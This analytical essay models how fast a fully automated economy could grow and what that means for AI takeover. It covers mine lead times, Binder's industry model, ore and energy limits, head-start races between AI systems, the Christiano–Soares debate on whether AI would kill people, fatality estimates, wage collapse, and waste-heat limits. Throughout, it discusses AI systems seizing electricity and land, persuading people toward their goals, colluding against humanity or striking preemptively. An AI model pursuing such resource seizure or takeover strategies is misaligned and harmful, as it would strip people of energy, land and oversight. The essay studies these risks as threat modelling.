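It is tempting to think that if a mine takes three years to build, an economy that needs mines cannot double faster than every three years. But people can build many mines at the same time. If demand for metal doubles every year, it will be eight times larger in three years. The economy can keep up if, for every mine now operating, it already has seven more under construction. In general:

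capacity under construction ÷ capacity in operation = 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time) − 1

| Lead time | Doubling every year | Every three months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.4 | 3 | 63 |
| 3 years | 7 | 4,095 | about 70 billion |
| 10 years | 1,023 | about 1 trillion | about 10³⁶ |

Most of the seven new mines for every existing one would be barely started. If builders spread their spending evenly over the three years, the work already done would cost about as much as 2.4 finished mines. If existing mines made up 4% of an economy's capital, the unfinished ones would tie up capital worth almost another 10%, which would slow growth but not stop it.

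Nobody could build 70 billion mines for each one in operation. An industry that doubled every month would have to get its materials another way, such as by scrapping existing buildings and machines or by using common substances collected wherever it was. The small replicators in the case for exclusion within days would use common substances. Ordinary factories that somehow reached monthly doubling could sustain it only until they ran out of scrap.

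The bottom row of the table is a problem even for annual doubling. If every new mine needed ten years of exploration, study and construction, an economy would have to work on a thousand sites for each mine in use. But mining companies have already explored many deposits that they don't plan to mine soon. Identified copper resources are about 2.1 billion tonnes. The first doubling of the world's copper stock would take about 0.8 billion tonnes and the second about 1.6 billion, so an automated economy would need new discoveries before it finished the second.

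Lead times matter most at the beginning. An eightfold rise in metal production would require seven new mines for each one now operating, and nobody is building that many because nobody expects demand to rise so much. If AI systems started the extra mines on the day they gained control, metal production could rise only a little for almost three years, mostly through recycling and running existing mines harder. An AI that expected a race could avoid some of this delay by persuading people to start the mines earlier.

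The calculation also assumes that the builders know how much metal they will need. If growth were faster than planned, they would run short for years, and if it were slower, they would have wasted machines on unneeded mines.

### From today's economy to a fast-growing one

Binder's doubling time of about a year applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries for growth. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to grow that fast. Binder has modelled how long the shift to that mix would take, first with a simple calculation and then industry by industry.

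In the simple version, investors put a fixed share of the existing economy's output into a new, fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Its capital after t years is

K = (sY ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

- K is the automated sector's capital.
- Y is the existing economy's yearly output.
- s is the share of Y that investors put into the automated sector each year.
- g is the maximum growth rate.

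Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy does. If it takes c dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, that happens after

t = ln(1 + gc ÷ s) ÷ g

The share s is inside a logarithm, so it affects the answer much less than the growth rate does. If investors put in 13% of output, about what the United States now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it takes about twelve. So a group of AI systems that controlled a thousandth of the economy's output would be about seven years behind one that controlled all its investment, if nobody interfered with either.

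The full model covers 71 industries. A hypothetical planner decides how much to invest in each, aiming for the fastest-growing mix of industries without letting anyone's consumption fall below today's level. Machinery and metal production double within months because current output is so small compared with what fast growth requires. Construction takes longer, and electricity takes longest because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder treats electricity as the best single measure of the economy's size.

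| Assumptions | Electricity doubles | Quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Plants run as they do now | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |
| Plants run around the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Around the clock, with half-year construction delays and half of output reinvested | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Around the clock, with one-year delays and 30% of output reinvested | 6.7 years | over 10 years |

Binder concludes from the third row that electricity would double in about four years and again in another two. The first doubling takes longest because the economy has to build up its machinery and construction industries before it can build much else.

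Reinvesting more than about 70% of output would not speed up the first doubling, because machine makers and builders could not expand any faster. Repurposing existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, because most of that capital either makes things people need or is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

Machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, would be in short supply at first. Binder expects high prices to bring idle factories back into use. If those factories hired more workers, as he thinks they might, people would be most useful to the automated economy just as it started to grow.

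The machine-tool shortage should not last long. According to Binder, in about a month the industry could make as many tools as went into building it. In an economy that ran entirely on electricity, a power industry using today's solar panels would need about 1.6 years to generate as much electricity as went into building it. Machine tools are therefore likely to limit growth for the first year or two, while electricity would limit it for much longer.

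Binder's model and Denain and Rivière's study reach similar robot numbers by very different methods. Binder's automated economy has about 20 million robots after four years, while Denain and Rivière think 5 to 10 million humanoids a year is plausible three years after a surge in demand. Binder thinks the similarity shows only that his early figures are not absurd. His model has hundreds of millions of robots by its eighth year, and no study of component supply has tested that figure.

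His results depend a lot on the construction delays he assumes, which average about four to six months. Most power plants and mines now take far longer, so he is in effect assuming that AI removes nearly all the delay from permits and scarce equipment. He also assumes a planner who already knows which industries to expand, which is unrealistic because real investors would build too much of some things and too little of others. But the model starts from today's economy, and the change will be quicker if people have already built many more robots and data centres by the time full automation arrives.

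### Whether ore would run short

Fast growth would use up the best deposits and force miners to dig poorer ore. Binder assumes that the equipment needed to mine a tonne of metal is inversely proportional to the ore's grade, the share of metal in the rock. If the grade halves, miners have to dig and crush twice as much rock to get the same amount of metal.

Copper is his most important case. Average ore grades have fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would mean mining about as much copper as people have mined in all of history.

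| Size of the economy | Copper grade at the margin | Mining equipment per tonne, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

These increases hardly affect the growth rate, because mining is only about 1% of output. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much equipment, growth would slow only from 79% to 77% a year. Iron matters more for an economy made of machinery, but it is plentiful, and the worst ore in use is only about half as rich as the best.

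The geologist Brian Skinner gave a reason to doubt that costs would keep rising this smoothly. Above a grade of about 0.1%, copper forms separate mineral grains that miners can pick out of crushed rock. Below that, single copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy ten times today's size would be mining ore close to the 0.1% grade. Binder agrees that his estimates probably don't hold at such low grades.

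Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium wire needs about 60% more cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and aluminium is the most common metal in the Earth's crust. Gold and silver are harder to replace. One reader of Binder's post calculated that extracting today's output of both from common rock would cost more than the world economy produces. The reader accepted that people would use less as prices rose, but pointed out that electronics depend on gold.

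The same might be true of other metals that are cheap in total but essential in small amounts. Strong magnets that work at high temperatures need dysprosium, which occurs mixed with other rare earths. To get enough of it, miners might have to dig up 50 to 100 times as much unwanted material. That would be wasteful but affordable, and motors can work without rare earths if they are larger or less powerful. Such shortages would probably slow production of particular products for a while, but not stop the whole economy.

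A critic of Forethought's study made the more basic objection that robots cannot build factories without materials. He argued that cheap labour would make everything else factories need expensive, and that new mines would take too long to bring prices down. A co-author replied that the estimate already includes the cost of materials, because it is based on the output of real factories and mines, and that people have usually found new deposits or substitutes when prices rose. The critic answered that he was questioning the timing, not whether the minerals exist. He is probably right about the first few years, before new mines could open. After that, the lead-time calculation supports Forethought's estimate.

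### Whether energy would run short

Oil is the only resource that Binder expects to run out. People have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels, and current technology could recover about 1.5 trillion more. He estimates that building a second economy the size of today's would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, including the fuel that people and machines would burn in the meantime. Reaching five times today's economy would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion, more than current technology could recover. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal would last much longer. As a reader pointed out, factories can turn gas and coal into liquid fuel, so machines that need oil could keep running for some time.

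Binder therefore also calculates how fast the economy could grow with other sources of energy. The table assumes round-the-clock production, and 2030 costs for nuclear and solar power.

| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, as now | 79% | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times harder to extract | 58% | 14 months |
| Nuclear power | 50% | 17 months |
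| Solar power with four hours of batteries | 45% | 18 months |

At today's costs, Binder expects an electric economy to take closer to two years than one to double. The solar figure is optimistic even for 2030, because four hours of batteries cannot keep a factory running overnight, let alone through a cloudy week. He agreed when a reader raised this objection. Adding more batteries would slow growth further, while shutting the factories at night would give up much of the advantage of robots that can work around the clock. AI systems that cared only about speed might prefer to burn coal and gas for as long as they could.

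## Whether rivalry between AI systems makes it faster

An AI system without a rival would have little reason to hurry, so one that burned coal just to save time would probably have a rival. Rivalry could exclude people sooner by making industry grow faster, or by making any contestant that slows down for people's sake fall behind. The effect on growth is modest, but a contestant that slows down can fall very far behind, depending on how fast industry is already doubling.

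### How much faster rivals would build

In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder expects a military build-up or a race between countries to push reinvestment very high, because rivals would soon overtake anyone who reinvested less. He finds that, with round-the-clock production and half-year construction delays, an economy that reinvested 30% of its output would double its electricity supply in 5.3 years and quadruple it in 8.5. At 70%, these would take 4.1 and 6 years, and reinvesting more would bring no further gain.

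Rivalry makes somewhat more difference later. Once the economy has the right mix of industries, reinvesting everything instead of half shortens the doubling time from 20 months to about a year. A thousandfold expansion then takes ten years instead of seventeen. But rivalry alone could not shorten the doubling time from a year to a week.

Rivalry could even slow growth. Output spent on weapons and fortifications, like output spent on consumer goods, does not add factories. If rivals spent half their output on arms, their industry would take about 20 months to double, and longer if their factories were bombed.

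Competing AI systems that did not care about people might get electricity faster by taking what homes and offices use now than by building new power stations. People could then lose their power supply in the first months of a race, before the economy had grown much. Binder's model rules this out by keeping people's consumption from falling, and Binder does not calculate how much time the AI systems would save.

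### Christiano's argument and Soares's reply

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that an AI with no concern for people would kill everyone because it would have a use for the energy in living things and in sunlight. It would also want to stop people from building a second superintelligence, which might be a real threat to it.

Christiano replied that Soares should ask how much the AI would gain. He guessed that killing people would increase its resources by only a trillionth to a billionth. The gain is so small because nearly everything an AI could ever use lies in other galaxies. The expansion of the universe carries those galaxies out of reach over billions of years, so an AI that waited a month might lose about one part in a hundred billion of these resources.

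Christiano thinks that an AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill a lot of people. He guessed that avoiding this would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. The delay would be hours or days on MIRI's view of how fast an AI could advance, which he finds implausible.

He argued that keeping people alive would take so small a share of resources that even a tiny preference for doing so would outweigh the gain from killing them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. Soares's worry about a second superintelligence did not change the calculation much. Another participant pointed out that several superintelligent guards for every living person would take few resources compared with the energy people need to stay alive.

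Rivalry gives AI systems more reason to hurry. If they all develop a few days faster, the total resources they eventually get barely increase, but an AI that develops a few days faster than its rivals can end up with a much larger share. Christiano therefore thought that people were most likely to die because AI systems in conflict had to grow quickly or seize resources to win. He thought it less likely that an AI would kill everyone merely because it was indifferent to them and wanted the resources.

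Soares answered that he did not expect long fights over resources. He suspected that they disagreed about how hard it is for a single AI to gain an advantage large enough to end such a fight quickly. He admitted that he had not thought much about these details.

Neither supported his view with a calculation. Soares's reply works best if one AI pulls ahead before factories matter, because then there is no race. If the winner emerges only after some industrial growth, every AI has a reason to hurry until then, and even a short race could do a lot of damage.

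### What a head start is worth

A simple model can test Christiano's claim about a few days. Suppose two AI systems have equally large industries that double every T days. If one of them pauses for d days, the other becomes larger by a factor of

2^(d ÷ T)

The table shows how much larger the rival becomes.

| Length of pause | Doubling every year | Every 30 days | Every week | Every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
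| 1 day | 0.2% | 2.3% | 10% | 2-fold |
| 1 week | 1.3% | 18% | 2-fold | 128-fold |
| 30 days | 6% | 2-fold | 20-fold | a billionfold |

A few days could easily decide a contest between industries that double in size every week or faster. If they doubled every year, as Binder expects with existing technology, a few days of growth would add less than 1% to their size.

Even so, a 6% loss is large compared with one part in a hundred billion. Suppose the two systems eventually divided everything in proportion to their size. If they doubled yearly, the one that paused for a month would get 48.6% instead of half, losing nearly 3% of what it could have had. That is a few billion times what an AI with no rivals would lose from the same pause. If the two systems doubled weekly, the one that paused would lose about 90%.

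In a race, the slight concern that Christiano was counting on might therefore not be enough to protect people. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists this possibility in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Like Christiano, he thinks sparing people would probably delay an AI by less than a month and reduce its eventual resources by well under a billionth. But he warns that slight concern would not be enough if AI systems were in an industrial race, could not coordinate, and would each lose a substantial share by holding back. He calls concern large if an AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources for people. In the example with yearly doubling, it would have to give up about thirty times that.

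The table probably exaggerates how much the pressure rises with faster growth, because it assumes that the pause lasts equally long at every growth rate. If the AI needed the time to build shelters or move its factories away from people, faster factories would finish the job sooner. If the work sped up in proportion to growth, a one-month pause at yearly doubling would shrink to 14 hours at weekly doubling, and the loss would be 6% in both cases. Christiano's guess of hours or days on MIRI's view fits this pattern. The twentyfold loss applies only if the AI spends the month on things that better factories can't speed up much, such as persuading people to move.

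Sparing people might also require lasting restrictions instead of a pause. An AI that left farmland alone and burned less fuel might grow 10% more slowly for as long as the race lasted. It would be half its rival's size after the rival had doubled ten times, and a quarter after twenty. The loss depends on the number of doublings, so slower growth would delay it without reducing it.

An AI could look for ways to keep people alive that use fewer resources. Greenblatt notes that an AI with very little concern for people might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere but keep the survivors in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. He thinks scanning might take only about a trillionth of its resources, much less than preserving the Earth. An AI under pressure from rivals would have a strong reason to choose the option that uses the least. People in a shelter would survive but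 lose their land and climate.

### When a lead grows and when it stops mattering

In the model, both industries keep doubling at the same steady rate, so the leader's advantage stays the same. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines what happens if growth speeds up instead. The leader then keeps pulling ahead and could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output, although it would have to try hard.

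The learning curve for robots shows how this works. Suppose the growth rate doubles with every three doublings of production, and the follower is always a month behind. The leader is 6% larger when its industry doubles every year, about eight times larger when it reaches weekly doubling, and about 500 times larger when it reaches daily doubling. (The weekly figure is lower than the twentyfold in the table because the leader was growing more slowly earlier in the month.)

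But this assumes that each side learns only from its own factories. Followers might keep up by copying the leader's technology, an objection described as fairly convincing in Forethought's study. A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* doubted that they could, because once AI systems did all the research, no human employees would know the secrets and there would be nobody to bribe or recruit as a spy. The reader thought even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

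RAND, an American research institute, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that followers can no longer close through policy or competition. The leader builds this lead by putting its AI to work and reinvesting the proceeds in better AI. This partly supports Soares, because one contestant could win without fighting. But such a lead would help people less if it took many doublings to build, because the contestants would be racing the whole time.

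How limited resources are divided also affects how much a lead matters. If rivals have already split the land and fuel between them, the slower one just fills its own territory a month later. But if everything goes to whoever gets there first, a month's delay could permanently leave the slower one with nothing.

The model also leaves out fighting. Having 6% more machines would seldom decide a war, but having twenty times as many probably would. Between those extremes, the outcome depends largely on whether attack or defence takes more resources. If defence takes few, a smaller AI can keep what it has and lose only the chance to expand. It could then spare people without losing what it has, even while its rivals grew faster.

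### Bargains, property and a single winner

If all the competing systems paused for the same month, none would gain on the others, and each would lose only a hundred-billionth of its resources, the same as it would lose without rivals. So they could remove nearly all the pressure to ignore people by agreeing to slow down together.

But AI systems could also reach an agreement that left people out. One participant in the discussion beneath *But why would the AI kill us?* wrote that several AI systems could divide the universe between them and "forget to include humanity". Another replied that AI systems might also trade with people, and that nobody had explained why they would find it easier to cooperate with one another than with people. A third expected them to cooperate against people in any case. Colonial powers constantly fought one another but still conquered other peoples.

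The colonial comparison shows that rivalry among the strong does not protect the weak, but not that all of the strong would be indifferent to them. If even one AI system in the race cared about people, it could offer the others something in return for a joint pause. They should accept even a small offer, because they would lose almost nothing by pausing. It would be difficult to make sure that they kept their word.

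Slow growth makes an agreement between AI systems easier to enforce. Suppose it takes 60 days to discover that an AI has broken the agreement and to respond. In that time, the cheater's industry would grow by 12% if it doubles every year, but to 380 times its original size if it doubles every week, and the others may then be unable to punish it. AI systems could presumably inspect one another much faster than governments do, but the faster their industries grew, the faster the inspections would have to be.

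Enforceable property rights would help for a similar reason, since an AI system that fell behind would keep what it owned. It would still lose out on anything nobody owned yet, such as the deep sea or other planets. One participant in the discussion asked why anyone should expect property rights to survive a takeoff that lasted only a couple of years. Even if property rights survived between AI systems, people would benefit only if those rights covered their land too.

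The same participant thought it plausible that several groups of AI systems would compete, but put the chance at no more than 80%. If a single AI won early instead, the race would end and the winner would again give up almost nothing by sparing people. Their survival would then depend on whether the winner cared about them at all.

There could also be fewer rivals than there are AI systems. Millions of copies of one model might share goals and act together, leaving only as many rivals as there are models. However, different owners could give the copies conflicting instructions, and the copies might grow apart as they learned from different work. Someone else in the discussion asked for a better argument that an AI improving itself would behave as one agent instead of many competing ones, because nothing observed so far behaves that way. How AI systems would bargain over land and factories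 is largely guesswork, since none of them owns any yet.

People might be useful to a competing AI for a while, as allies as well as workers. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might avoid killing people to keep human allies during a transition. That reason would disappear once one side was clearly winning.

### Why restraint might not last

Binder argues that it would be very hard to stop automated growth altogether, even if most governments wanted to. If one American state banned the robots, factories would move to the next state. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If both gave them up, they would still have to stop every other country from using them. Binder concludes that someone would use them, because the temptation would never go away.

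Greenblatt makes a similar point about AI systems. Some might not want to expand quickly, perhaps because they disliked change. But even if only a few did, growth would still be fast unless the others reached an agreement with them or fought them.

Both arguments are stronger when there are many possible defectors. Two or three AI systems that controlled nearly all industry could watch one another more easily than almost two hundred countries can. A small defector would also need time to catch up. If it started with a thousandth of its rivals' industry and they did not grow, it would need about ten doublings to match them. They would have about ten years to notice and respond if its industry doubled every year, but only about ten weeks if it doubled every week.

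An AI system that expects to fall behind its rival has a reason to attack early. If growth is speeding up, each doubling widens the gap, so its best chance of winning is at the beginning. The leader can work this out too, and might strike first to avoid being attacked. This can happen even if neither wants a war, as long as each doubts the other's intentions and surprise gives a large advantage.

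The Forethought study deliberately leaves aside whether other countries would use force against one that was pulling ahead. A war at the start of a race could destroy people's power stations and farms long before the machines needed the land. In that case, the doubling time of factories would be a poor guide to how soon people lost what they need.

### How many people might die

In 2023, Christiano thought that if AI systems took over, there was about a 50% chance that billions of people would die. He said he had not thought about the number much, because he considered anything between 10% and 90% unacceptable.

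Greenblatt began with a similar figure in the discussion beneath Soares's essay, where he put the chance that AI would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, with a two-thirds chance in those cases that it would kill everyone. He later lowered the 50% to about 20%, and put the chance that more than half of all people would die at 40%. In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction and an average death toll of about half of all people across the possible outcomes.

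In his notes, he estimates about an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, might reward them for it. He allows about a 20% chance that a slight reason would not be enough. After adjusting for the possibility of much greater concern for people, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone. He attributes most of the remaining deaths to the takeover itself, including failed attempts.

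An uncoordinated race shares the 20% with two other explanations, that the AI is too impatient to wait and that it never gets round to acting on such a minor concern. Greenblatt therefore seems to think such a race is less important than Christiano did, although he counts some deaths from conflict under takeover. The head-start model suggests that if a race did happen, slight concern for people would not be enough to save them at almost any growth rate. The important uncertainty is whether the AIs could coordinate to avoid a race.

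A reader who replied to Greenblatt put the chance that AI systems would have even a slight reason to keep people alive at no more than 10 to 15%. The reader argued that an AI whose developers had made it value people in the right way would probably not have taken over. On this estimate, rivalry would hardly affect whether people survived, because even an AI without competitors would probably have no reason to spare them.

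These estimates give very little information about speed. Greenblatt counts humanity as extinct if the takeover causes everyone to die within 300 years, so his 25% covers both a catastrophe that takes a few days and one that takes several generations.

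## How much growth it takes before people lose energy, land or a livable climate

Industrial growth deprives people only when it takes something they need, which can happen in three ways. The owners of machines can outbid people for land, food and energy. Whoever controls the machines can take people's property by force or by changing the law. Or industry can damage the environment so badly that people cannot live in it, even if they keep their homes and savings.

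Outbidding people for energy or land requires only that it be scarce and that a buyer be richer, so this could begin in the first year of a robot boom. Seizing people's property requires control of police, courts or weapons, but no growth. Overheating the planet requires the most growth. Data centres would have to double their power use about fourteen times before their heat alone warmed the Earth by roughly 2°C.

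### How wages could fall below the cost of living

Most people buy their food and energy with wages, so they could lose both if machines did their jobs for less. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo concludes that once computers can do all valuable work, wages move towards the cost of the computing needed for the same job. Binder estimates that robots and computers could replace a worker for about 8% of the worker's wage. If wages fell that far, an American labourer on $40,000 a year would end up with about $3,200. Goods made by robots would be cheaper by then, so $3,200 might buy more of them than it does now, but it might buy much less land.

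Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains why land matters so much. He uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

- A is the level of technology.
- L is the number of workers, including AI systems that can do everything people do.
- K is the amount of capital, such as machines and buildings.
- W is the amount of land, which nobody can increase.
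- a, b and c add up to one and show how much each input contributes.

In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. The table shows what happens when AI makes the workforce a thousand times larger, using made-up values of 0.55 for a, 0.35 for b and 0.1 for c.

| What changes | Output | Wage | Rent on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand times more workers | 45-fold | falls by 96% | 45-fold |
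| A thousand times more workers and machines | 500-fold | halves | 500-fold |
| The same, with technology twice as good | 1,000-fold | unchanged | 1,000-fold |

The top row shows Barnett's short-run worry. The world's stock of computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would take a huge amount of planning and slow permitting. If AI workers multiplied much faster than the things they work with, wages could crash quickly. In the middle row, the machines keep up with the AI workers, but wages still halve because land is scarce. In the bottom row, better technology makes up for the scarcity of land.

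Landowners get much richer in every row. A wage buys only a thousandth as much land as before, even in the row where it still buys the same amount of other goods.

Barnett expects better technology to support wages for many years, but not forever. Even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stopped improving, scarce land and energy would push wages down. If all workers were human, starvation would limit how far wages fell, because workers become scarcer when wages are too low to live on. AI workers would remove this limit, since they need only enough to cover their energy. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below the minimum people need to stay alive within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

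Forecasts for the next few years are much milder. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030, pay for cognitive work is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, and pay for other work grows faster than it would have. But rising pay would be little reassurance about later years. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sketches a future in which wages rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse before machines can do everything.

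Barnett's formula also gives a rough estimate of when rising rents could make food unaffordable. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person, and American cropland rents for about $400 a hectare a year. Renting the land that feeds one person therefore costs about $80 a year, or one five-hundredth of the labourer's $40,000 wage. Each doubling of the total workforce halves the land a wage can rent, so the rent would equal the whole wage after nine doublings. Someone earning $2,000 a year would reach that point after four or five.

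Those doublings would take a long time to start because the workforce already includes several billion people, and the world's roughly 100,000 humanoid robots would have to double about fifteen times just to match that number. The formula also treats all land alike, while machines could use deserts first. Wage earners in rich countries would therefore probably lose their jobs long before rents alone made food unaffordable.

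### Horses, shareholders and pensioners

Working horses show what can happen to workers who have only their labour. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work. Wassily Leontief, whose tables Binder uses, expected something similar to happen to human workers.

But people, unlike horses, can own land and shares and can vote. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) agree that full automation would make wages collapse, perhaps below subsistence, yet they expect most people to become much richer. People would live on investments, rent and government payments, as pensioners already do. Public social spending in developed countries has risen over the past century from less than 10% of GDP to between 15 and 35%.

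The main example is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce. Citizens can retire at 50, and their minimum pension is worth more than $5,700 a month. AI could do for everyone the work that migrants do for Qatari citizens. If automation raised American GDP and tax revenue tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay adults an average of over $150,000 a year.

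Barnett and colleagues run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work as soon as possible, so they have a financial interest in their claim being true. They also admit that people with almost no capital might starve, though they think the risk is quite small for citizens of rich democracies, who are a minority of the world's population.

Binder, by contrast, points out that rulers who get their money from oil can ignore their people, and often do. He thinks full automation could put every government in that position. Qatar shows that such a government can be generous, but not that most would be.

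Even people who own shares in the industry could be priced out of land while getting richer. Suppose the competitors reinvest everything they earn and their wealth doubles every year. A pensioner with shares in the same industry spends half of what she earns on them, so her wealth doubles every two years. After ten years she is 32 times richer, but her share of all wealth has fallen to 1/32 of what it was. She can buy far more factory-made goods, but if the price of land has kept up with total wealth, she can afford only 1/32 as much land as before.

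That could make both sides partly right. People with shares might live in luxury for years if food and electricity stayed cheap, while gradually losing the ability to compete for land. A tax on machines' output could prevent this if it grew as fast as the machines did, and so could a law that reserved farmland for food. Both require a government that can enforce them on whoever owns the machines.

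### Companies and governments that no longer need people

Governments could lose that ability without a coup, as they do in Critch's story about automated companies, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The companies trade mainly with one another. They find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Lawyers cannot easily show that the companies are doing harm, because the test in competition law is whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods. Even the companies' own boards cannot tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them.

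In one version, some countries regulate the companies loosely, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or become less important. By the time people ask their governments to shut the companies down, doing so would mean a civil war against the companies and everybody who depends on them.

Companies like these would also not need human customers, since they could sell metal, robots and mines to one another. Falling human wages would therefore do little to slow them.

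Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that the economy and the state mostly serve people because they depend on people. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumers' spending is about 70% of GDP, so companies make money by producing what workers want to buy. Governments needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. If AI did the work and taxes on AI companies paid for the state, governments would have much less reason to do either.

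This could happen without any AI system seeking power, because competition pushes companies to automate, as in Critch's story. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on influencing politicians and public opinion to make further automation easier. Societies have treated people terribly before, and could change for the worse within a few years. But they always relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues fear that automation would remove this limit on how badly societies can treat people.

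Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable or even grow richer, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. For example, food could become unaffordable even if entertainment stayed cheap. This might happen because AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or because companies stop maintaining the supply chains people rely on, since other customers pay more.

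The argument is convincing about incentives, but a country can support people it does not need. Rich countries spend heavily on elderly and disabled people who do little work and pay little tax. But those people can vote and have relatives who work, so their treatment is weak evidence of how people would be treated if hardly anybody worked.

We can also infer little about speed from the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled before machines could replace most workers, governments and companies would still need people. If progress continued, people could lose their political influence before industry had doubled once, because influence depends on who does the work, not on how much industry there is.

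### Taking energy and land by force

Seizing resources from people could be quicker than outbidding them, because it doesn't require building new capacity first. The world's power stations generate about 3,500 gigawatts on average, and data centres used about 55 gigawatts in 2025. An alliance of AI systems that seized the whole electricity supply would have about as much power as data centres would use after six doublings from that level. If industry doubled every year, the seizure would save the alliance about six years of growth.

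It could not use most of the electricity at once, because it would need about sixty times as many chips, robots and other machines as it had. Seizing electricity is therefore most useful to a contestant that already has more machines than it can power. Taking people's electricity would also stop water pumps, refrigerators and hospitals, so people could start to die within days, even though the machines' industry had hardly grown.

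Land is easier to take gradually. A government can legally cancel leases, rezone farmland or force owners to sell. The owners might receive a fair price but still find nobody willing to sell them food. The speed depends on how soon the AI systems, or the people who control them, can overcome resistance.

### How many doublings before the planet overheats

Machines that left people's property alone could still make the Earth too hot to live on. The waste heat that limits Freitas's tiny replicators would also limit ordinary industry. The 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* identifies the Earth's ability to shed that heat as the hardest physical limit to engineer around.

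Data centres are a convenient starting point because their energy use is fairly well known. The International Energy Agency put it at about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. It was about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, which is the 55 gigawatts already mentioned. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), by the astrophysicists Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam, puts humanity's total energy use at about 20 terawatts (20,000 gigawatts). Data centres' energy use would have to grow about 360-fold, or double about 8.5 times, to match that.

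The Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, or 122,000 terawatts in total. If machines ran on fuel or nuclear power and released 1% as much heat, they would add about 1,200 terawatts, or 2.4 watts per square metre. That is about 22,000 times the power that today's data centres use, or 14.4 doublings.

A warm body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the planet would warm until:

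new temperature = old temperature × (1 + f)^¼

Temperatures are in kelvin, and f is the added heat as a share of absorbed sunlight. With f at 0.01 and an average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C), the Earth warms by 0.7°C. The full warming would be larger, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which adds about 3.9 watts per square metre, eventually warms the Earth by 3°C. At the same ratio, an f of 0.01, which adds 2.4 watts per square metre, would warm it by nearly 2°C.

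People could survive 2°C of extra warming, although harvests would suffer. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that warming of 11 to 12°C would make most of the places where people now live too hot and humid for a human body to cool itself. Reaching 12°C would take about 8,000 terawatts at the same ratio, which is less than three doublings beyond the 1% mark. (The ratio may not hold for such extreme warming, but an error of a factor of two would shift the answer by only one doubling.)

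| Data centres' energy use | Doublings | Yearly doubling | Monthly | Weekly | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equals all human energy use, 20 TW | 8.5 | 8.5 years | 8.5 months | 8.5 weeks | 8.5 days |
| Releases 1% of absorbed sunlight as heat, 1,200 TW | 14.4 | 14.4 years | 14.4 months | 14.4 weeks | 14.4 days |
| Releases enough heat for 12°C of warming, 8,000 TW | 17.1 | 17 years | 17 months | 17 weeks | 17 days |

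To fit fourteen doublings into one week, industry would have to double every twelve hours. No factory in the estimates comes close. The fastest solar power system Binder could design doubles in about nine days, so fourteen doublings would take more than four months. Only tiny self-copying machines like those Freitas and Drexler considered could do it in a week.

Data centres' electricity use is growing far more slowly. It rose by about 17% in 2025. At that rate it would double every four and a half years, match all human energy use in almost forty years and reach the 1% mark in more than sixty.

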